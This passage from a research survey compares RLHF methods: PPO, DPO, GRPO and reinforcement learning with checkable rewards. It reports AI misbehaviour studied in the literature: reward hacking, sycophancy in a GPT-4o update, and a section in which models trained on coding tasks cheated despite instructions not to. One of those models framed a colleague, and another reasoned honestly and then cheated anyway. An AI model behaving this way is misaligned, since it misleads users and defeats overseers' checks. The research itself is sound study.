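PPO needed careful tuning to get this far. With a batch of 64 responses, the standard version solved only 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the SFT model it started from. Normalising the advantages, which puts them on a common scale within each batch, raised this to 38.1%. A larger batch then raised it to 42.3%. Finally, letting the reference model slowly follow the policy, which loosens the KL penalty as training goes on, raised it to 44.4%. On dialogue, Xu and colleagues' PPO model beat the dataset's preferred responses 57% of the time and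 lost 22%, while Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO model won 32% on a similar test. Tuning can't account for the whole difference, because all three changes together raised the dialogue score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

### When theory favours each method

A reward model learns from the same preference pairs as DPO, so it can't contain any information about people's preferences that the pairs lack. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why it could still help. The first concerns what each model can represent.

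They assume unlimited data and perfect training, and ask which method gets closer to the best policy under the shared objective:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Both methods find it | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy can't | Reward-model RL does at least as well | Either can win |

When only the policy is limited, it must make some mistakes. Reward-model RL has the true reward and can find the policy whose mistakes lose the least reward. DPO finds the policy that best predicts the recorded preferences, which may not earn the most reward, and training it on fresh responses doesn't necessarily help. When only the reward model is limited, it loses information that DPO would have kept. If both are limited in exactly the same way, ordinary DPO and reward-model RL perform equally well, and online DPO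 can outperform them.

Shi and colleagues think the policy's task is usually harder than the reward model's. A reward model only scores finished responses, whereas a policy trained with DPO has to account, at every token, for how the reference model would probably continue and how good the result would be. This would explain why small reward models can be used to train large policies. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

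A learned reward model can also need less data than DPO when people care about only a few of the features in which responses differ. Shi and colleagues prove this in a two-token example with d features, of which k matter. With n preference pairs, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k · log(d)/n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n once there is enough data. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k · log(d) is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs if the constants were equal. DPO can't benefit from the small number of relevant features because its target mixes the reward with the reference model's behaviour.

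This result needs an estimator that searches directly for the few features that matter, which generally takes a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues also analyse an estimator that needs less computation, but its guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of k · log(d)/n. When there are enough pairs for the limit on DPO to apply, that guarantee is no better than DPO's. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator, so the proof shows that a large saving is possible, but not that developers get it.

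Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2-large broadly agreed with the theory. Reward-model RL did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but worse when they trained only the last layers of the reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, separate reward models ranked responses better than DPO did, especially when data were scarce.

They also use the theory to explain earlier results, including one by Ivison and colleagues in which PPO beat DPO when given a good reward model. They argue that PPO lost the film-review experiment in the original DPO paper because its reward model was weak. This explanation is less convincing, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that had direct access to the true reward. The theory assumes that each method finds its best policy, which PPO often fails to do.

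### Explicit and implicit rewards

DPO's implicit reward can rank responses, so researchers can compare it with an explicit reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both on the same preference data, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on test pairs from the same dataset. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

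The gap also affected the trained policies. Lin and colleagues ran two extra rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, labelling the new responses with either the explicit reward model or the implicit one. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, rule out the popular explanation that the implicit reward has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models on a puzzle that involves finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. After training, the implicit reward told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward model, although the language model behind it never wrote a valid route.

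Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each kind of reward model depends on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores the internal vector for a response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. The implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the particular tokens in the response, so a paraphrase can score very differently. To test this explanation, they trained both kinds of model to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing, using a few fixed phrasings, and both learned those phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had taught the implicit model to prefer the wrong answer when the phrasing was new.

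The results on real data were less dramatic. Among models trained on general chat, implicit rewards did worse than explicit reward models when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but as well or better when the test moved to mathematics or code. Explicit models don't generalise better everywhere, but developers who want a scorer for chat have good reason to train a separate one.

A model that ranks responses well also does not necessarily write good ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found almost no relationship between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the policy among models of the same size. The weakness of the implicit reward matters mainly when someone uses it to label new data.

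### What happens when the policy trains too hard

Critics of reward-model RL argue that its main strength, the ability to score responses nobody has read, is also a danger. When the reward model overrates one of these responses, training makes that response more likely.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. As they optimised policies against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell.

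With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold reward well:

- reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)
- picking the best of n responses: R = d · (a − b · d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold reward improves at first, and b measures how soon the proxy's errors offset that improvement. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the peak is a reward of 1.36 at a KL divergence of about 7.4. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to a reward of 1.79 at a KL divergence of about 20. Larger reward models had almost the same a but a smaller b, so the policy could train for longer and reach a higher gold reward.

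Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 preference pairs did barely better than chance, and that more pairs helped beyond that point. Larger policies exploited the proxy no more than small ones did. At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with a KL penalty had no more gold reward than runs without one. The penalty worked much like stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

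How early to stop should depend on how much data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of pairs and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes log M, moving further from the reference model has no guaranteed benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as many pairs justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

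Aouad and colleagues tested the role of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 pairs. The best achievable reward did grow very slowly with data. In several settings, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They selected and reweighted existing responses instead of training policies, so PPO may behave differently.

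### Sycophancy

The best-known case of a policy exploiting human approval is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes it worse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Under light training, the model agrees with false beliefs more often if its existing agreeing responses score higher on average than its correcting ones. Under heavier training, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can be enough to cause this increase.

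A slight bias in annotators' choices can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and annotators choose an agreeing response over a correction 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.2. The best policy at β = 0.1 then agrees about 65% of the time. DPO aims for the same policy, so it has the same problem even though it doesn't use a separate reward model.

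OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. One of the changes had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Combining rewards therefore carries the risk that a new one will weaken the effect of an existing one. Before the release, the model had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

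*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can fix sycophancy, because a choice between two responses doesn't show whether the annotator preferred the better answer or the more agreeable one. That seems right if developers only collect more of the same data, but they can also add other information. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing responses that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty requires a way to detect agreement, and it leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before training.

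Other remedies apply to any error in the reward model. Developers can use a larger reward model, collect more preference pairs or stop training sooner. They can also train several reward models and rely less on scores that vary between them. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles, and cautious scoring in general, reduce the damage from reward model errors.

### DPO overoptimises too

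Rafailov and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop DPO, found the same problem with DPO, even though it has no reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third preference loss called SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well.

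With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated most. IPO deteriorated less than the other two losses, with little or no decline at the largest size.

In reinforcement learning, the proxy reward model's score keeps rising after quality has started to fall, and in DPO, the loss hardly tracks quality at all. So with either method, the developer has to save copies of the policy during training and judge their responses by some measure that training didn't use.

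## The case for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

A verifier, such as an answer matcher or a set of tests, takes little compute to run and applies the same standard to every response. Supporters of RLVR argue that training can therefore continue long after a learned reward would have become unreliable.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, illustrates how much longer training can run with verifiers than with reward models. DeepSeek trained one model against verifiers for 10,400 steps. When it used reward models to make a later model more helpful and safe, it used them only for the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step run. It had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task any better. Lambert describes a reinforcement learning run for the open model Olmo 3.1 that took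 about 28 days on 224 processors. Performance was still rising when the team had to stop.

Checking can be slow, though. Tests for large software projects run so slowly that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's previous model.

### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1

Researchers had already trained models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. *Tulu 3* (2024) made this kind of training one stage in building a general chat model. The Tülu team took a model already trained with SFT and DPO and trained it further with PPO on about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, and half were instructions with constraints that a program could check. The team gave 10 points for a correct response and none for any other, then subtracted the usual KL penalty.

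The gains were modest. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition problems. The average over twelve benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points, and the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. At 70 billion parameters, the average barely changed. The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's, but this did worse on grade-school mathematics and made the other results noisier.

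Two months later, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which had a much simpler design and far larger gains. DeepSeek started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped SFT because it hypothesized that imitating human solutions would limit what the model tried. The prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own markers. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers, so it did not depend on how the model reasoned. At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions.

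Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, as the model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. This stage of training included no examples of that behavior, but the model may have seen some earlier. DeepSeek says the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

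R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed Chinese and English in a single response and met all the checkable constraints in only 46.6% of the prompts on a standard test of instruction following. To build R1, DeepSeek added rounds of SFT and, near the end, reward models for helpfulness and safety. The instruction-following score rose to 83.3%, while accuracy on AIME ended at 79.8%, hardly higher than R1-Zero's. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, credit R1 with making large-scale reinforcement learning the centrepiece of post-training, though many laboratories have since changed their recipes again.

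### How GRPO works

DeepSeek chose GRPO over PPO mainly to get rid of the value network, which is usually about as large as the policy. The value network also has a harder job when responses are long. A model that has made a mistake halfway through may notice and correct it later, so half a response is a poor guide to the final reward. GRPO doesn't try to predict the reward. It samples a group of responses to the same problem and computes each one's advantage from the group's rewards:

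A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes eight responses and the verifier passes two. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct responses start with an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones with −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives +1.73 and −0.58. If only one response had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a correct response more strongly when correct responses are rare.

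The rest works much like PPO, including the clipping, except that the KL penalty is added directly to the loss instead of being subtracted from the reward. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too.

In DeepSeek's comparison on competition mathematics, PPO did much worse than GRPO when PPO used its default setting for how much it relies on the value network, but it almost caught up once DeepSeek tuned that setting. Ahmadian and colleagues had already found that PPO was sensitive to the same setting with learned rewards.

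GRPO gets no training signal from a problem if all eight responses fail, because every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. When the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^8. At a success rate of 1%, that chance is about 8%, so more than nine in ten groups use compute without providing any signal.

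Before training, developers can filter out problems that are too hard or too easy. *SWE-Universe* (2026) did this with software tasks that a script marks as passed or failed, and a 30-billion-parameter model improved from about 32% to 42% on a benchmark of programming problems in several languages.

Another option is partial credit. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, set the reward to the share of requested checks that a program passes. A program that passes 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25, so a group of responses can provide a signal even if none fully succeeds. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts, using a close relative of GRPO. After about one pass through the tasks, the model did better on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE,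 which asks for new features in existing projects, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on a set of command-line tasks. All three work for Surge AI, which supplies training data of this kind, and each new score comes from a single run. Still, the pooled improvement was statistically significant, even on benchmarks released after they had collected their tasks.

### Does the training add new abilities?

GRPO can learn only when rewards differ, so critics suspect that RLVR just makes a model's existing successes more frequent. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

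A base model might solve one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 would be 26%, and its average pass@100 about 93%. If training made it solve the first problem 90% of the time and the second one never, pass@1 would rise to 45%, but pass@100 would drop to 50%. The model would be more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it could reach fewer solutions than before.

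*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and problems with images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models when given one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries.

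A model that gets hundreds of tries might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them it had given valid reasoning at least once. On the only two problems they checked, the base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that RLVR had added no new reasoning. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised its pass@k at every k they tested.

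Later work has found similar losses. In a run that Verma describes, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points to problems that the base model rarely solved, where repeated tries help most.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline but explains it differently. If a model solves a problem on about one try in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't improve that figure, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model tries. Most updates in an ordinary run go to problems like this, so pass@256 can fall even while the model is learning to solve new problems.

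Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times in a row. During training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems that it could solve before. Much of this loss came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

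Chen and colleagues then put most of the training weight on problems the model had failed in all eight tries. Ordinary GRPO ignores these problems, but they gave each wrong response a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average. This lowers the probability of the wrong answers the model keeps giving and leaves more for all other answers.

| Training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
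|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Weighted towards unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The weighted version kept most of the gain in pass@1 without reducing pass@256. The AIME figures are based on 30 problems, so the 10-point gain is three problems. Some of the newly solved problems may also have already been within reach, since a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

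*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256, in three families of models. Before reinforcement learning began, a teacher guided the models through problems near or beyond their limits. The result is useful to developers but is weaker evidence about RLVR itself, since the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning.

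Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training but present by the end. Both findings could be right, because the papers measured different things.

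Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time completes the whole solution about once in 27,000 tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore let a model solve a problem it would almost never have solved before. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), experiments in 2025 by Yuan and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues suggested that RLVR can teach models to combine skills from pretraining, but it remained unclear whether RLVR can teach entirely new skills.

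Something similar seems to happen with agents, models that act over many turns and see the result of each action. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested small models on code, database queries, tool use and a navigation game. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of tries grew.

The trained model's individual actions were no better on average. When Zhu and colleagues put the trained and base models in the same situation, the trained one chose the better action in 46.8% of cases on the coding task and 42.8% in the game. It did better at recovering from mistakes. Starting from the same error, it finished the coding task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the base model. Recovering takes extra turns, and the advantage shrank or disappeared when turns were tightly limited. This kind of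 training may not help much with a task where the first error can't be undone, such as making a payment.

These experiments don't show how much RLVR can improve a large model. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues' had 7 billion, and Zhu and colleagues' step-by-step comparison used one with 4 billion. R1-Zero had 671 billion and trained for 10,400 steps, compared with 140 in Chen and colleagues' runs. A stronger base model also solves harder problems at least occasionally, so reinforcement learning has more correct answers to reward. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would let a policy overtake its base model, and suggested training over many turns as one way forward.

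Mehta and colleagues' results are at least suggestive. Their trillion-parameter model solved none of the 66 difficult command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 before training and 7.6% of them after. But they gave each model only one try per task, so the original model might have solved some with more tries.

The dispute also matters less to developers of chatbots whose users read one answer per question. A solution that turns up once in 256 tries is valuable if a verifier can pick it out when the model is in use, but these users will rarely see it.

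### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can reject correct answers. The Tülu team found that models often solved a competition problem but wrote the answer in an unexpected format. Accepting several formats sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points. If a strict checker supplies the reward, some of the improvement will be better formatting. Chen and colleagues think better formatting explains part of the gain from short RLVR runs, and it may be related to reports that models improve even on random rewards.

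A checker can accept a correct answer that came from bad reasoning. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and the reward then reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to check them, and tasks such as creative writing have no single correct answer to check against.

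Code can pass its tests without doing what the user asked. DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests for thousands of competition problems whose official tests weren't public. It discarded any that known correct programs failed, then kept only the remaining tests that caught known wrong programs. Mehta and colleagues hid the tests for the requested behaviour from the model, so it couldn't write code to fit them. They also set the reward to zero if a change broke anything that had worked before. A program that meets all 12 new requirements but fails one of 100 existing tests gets no reward, so the model can't raise its reward by breaking old features to add new ones.

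Even an accurate verifier checks only part of what a developer wants. Some of the Tülu team's 8-billion-parameter runs reached 89.4% on grade-school mathematics, well above the released model, but did worse on other benchmarks. As the policy moved further from its starting point, its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. The team therefore saved copies throughout training and released an earlier one.

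### When cheating on tests spreads to other behaviour

More worryingly, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat in coding environments also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. The company uses these environments to train its own models.

Other groups couldn't repeat the experiment directly, because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, and reported the work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They gave the models programming problems in an environment with deliberate weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the task. In one version, the prompt described the weaknesses and told the model not to use them. In another, the models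 first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the weaknesses.

All four models learned to cheat in most runs with the prompt, despite the instruction not to. After training on the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's open models did.

The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. In the version with documents, the highest rate of misbehaviour, averaged over six tests, was 12.8%, in a 7-billion-parameter model. Most of that came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time. But the same model also misbehaved slightly more after training in an environment without the weaknesses, so cheating may not account for the whole increase. The evidence was clearer for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, but training on the documents had already raised its rate of misbehaviour before reinforcement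 learning began. The effect seems real, but it evidently depends on the model and on details of the training that nobody has yet identified.

The most direct remedy is to fix the weaknesses, but developers can't count on finding all of them. Another approach, inoculation prompting, tries to stop cheating from spreading if it occurs. During training, the prompt tells the model that it is allowed to use the weakness. The idea is that training then rewards the shortcut without also rewarding disobedience. Golechha and colleagues' prompt forbade cheating, so training rewarded both.

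A stronger KL penalty is another possible safeguard because it keeps the policy closer to a model that didn't cheat, but it can make cheating harder for a developer to spot by reading the model's reasoning. In these experiments, the 32-billion-parameter model with a higher penalty more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem in its reasoning and then cheated anyway.

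## The case that the algorithm matters less than the data and the model

The most direct way to test whether the data and the pretrained model matter more than the training method is to change one at a time and compare the effects.

### Changing one part at a time

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with Tülu 2 13B, a model built on Llama 2 that had already been through SFT. They tested each trained model on 11 benchmarks, grouped the results into six categories such as coding and safety, and averaged the categories. The starting model scored 56.8.

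Ivison and colleagues first ran DPO on 14 public preference datasets. The average score ranged from 51.5, with one set of votes from the website Chatbot Arena, to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Larger datasets weren't reliably better, since 9,270 pairs from one dataset did about as well as 158,530 from another. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the site's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. The best datasets had separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers averaged to choose the preferred answer in each pair.

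They then trained the same model with both DPO and PPO on five of the datasets, which they cut to at most 60,908 pairs each:

| Preference data | Average after DPO | Average after PPO | Gain from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

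Moving from the worst of these datasets to the best adds 6.3 points with either algorithm, while switching from DPO to PPO adds 0.7 on average. But the effect of switching varies by task. PPO was 2.9 points better than DPO at coding and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness, so the algorithm might matter more to someone building a coding assistant than the average suggests.

When Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion, the average score after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, even though the larger model was much better at picking the best of 16 responses. Most of the gain came from a grade-school mathematics benchmark, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the PPO run lowered the average slightly, to 62.4. Prompts did matter when mathematics was the only goal. With questions from the benchmark's training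 set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 46% before PPO to 62% after it.

Ivison and colleagues rank data first, then the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. But they tried 14 datasets and only two algorithms, which favours data because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options. A developer who already uses UltraFeedback can't gain 6.3 points by switching to it, but might still gain 1.2 points from PPO.

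The ranking of the factors also changed with the base model. When part of the work was repeated on Llama 3 8B, PPO beat DPO by 0.8 points (one sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the scores show PPO ahead). PPO averaged 65.8 with the larger reward model, and adding the mixed prompts then cut that to 58.9. The choice of prompts, which the paper had ranked last, therefore made the biggest difference.

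### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference tuning can improve a model even when the training responses are no better than what it can already write. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback after removing every response from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO, which paired the same responses with worse ones, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

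This is the delta learning that the Olmo 3 team later used, in which a model can still learn which way to improve from the difference between two poor responses. In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues started with a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading.

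A formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why DPO overshoots. Let π_c and π_d be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent. The policy that minimises DPO's loss is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · (π_c(y|x) / π_d(y|x))^(1/β)

Suppose a feature appears in 60% of chosen responses, 40% of rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of the feature by 2.25, so it appears in 69% of responses, more often than in the chosen ones. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 2.25^10, or about 3,300, and almost every response has the feature.

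Geng and colleagues also tried delta learning on a full training recipe. The Tülu 3 team had collected responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no judge. DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original data. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 57.5.

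They prove that this can work in a much simpler setting, where each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions and its accuracy depends on how closely that direction matches the correct one. Let α_s, α_c and α_d be the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The useful part of that push is

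(α_c − α_d) · (1 − α_s²)

The teachers' errors add noise, but in a space with many dimensions they rarely line up with the student's own. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the useful push is about 0.096. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student. If the student is already 95% accurate, the useful push from the same teachers is only about one-fourteenth as large.

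With real models, a difference in quality isn't always enough to improve the model being trained. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The gains grew with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the Tülu model worse. Both responses became less likely during training, as in likelihood displacement, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good answers.

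Researchers disagree about which response in a preference pair matters more. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, better chosen responses consistently improved the results, while changing the rejected ones made little difference. Geng and colleagues found that better chosen responses stopped helping much once they were as good as the model's own responses. The two groups used different models and data, which may explain the conflict. Either way, a developer can improve DPO a lot without changing its loss function. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by keeping DPO fixed and selecting pairs from several public datasets. The resulting mixture outperformed larger individual datasets.

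Delta learning is good evidence that developers don't need expensive responses. It is much weaker evidence that the algorithm doesn't matter, because SFT and DPO had opposite effects with the same chosen responses. SimPO also worked with the weak pairs, so the important choice seems to be whether the loss compares responses at all.

### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared about seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering users helpfully and harmlessly. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings, so no method had the advantage of a larger search.

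They put IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning in the leading group. Best-of-N cloning trains a model to imitate the best of several responses it has written. A larger Gemma model judged how often each trained model beat the SFT model it had started from:

| Algorithm | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
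| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Deep Q-network | 35% | 42% |

Their version of DPO was online, so its good result doesn't show how DPO would do with a fixed set of pairs. IPO was among the best methods for summaries, but in dialogue it barely beat the starting model.

Each win rate comes from 200 prompts and has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries could easily be chance. The judge was also only 70% accurate. If its mistakes were random, a model that always wrote the better response would win 70% of the time, and a true difference of 10 points between two methods would look like 4. GRPO's 75% is above that limit, so either chance raised it or the judge's mistakes weren't random. The leading methods could differ even if their win rates are tied.

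The lowest-ranked algorithms are easier to distinguish from the best ones. Deep Q-networks, a method known for its use on Atari games, made the model worse than before training. The study therefore shows that several well-tuned methods are hard to distinguish on short tasks with a small model, but not that any algorithm will work.

### Rankings that change with model size

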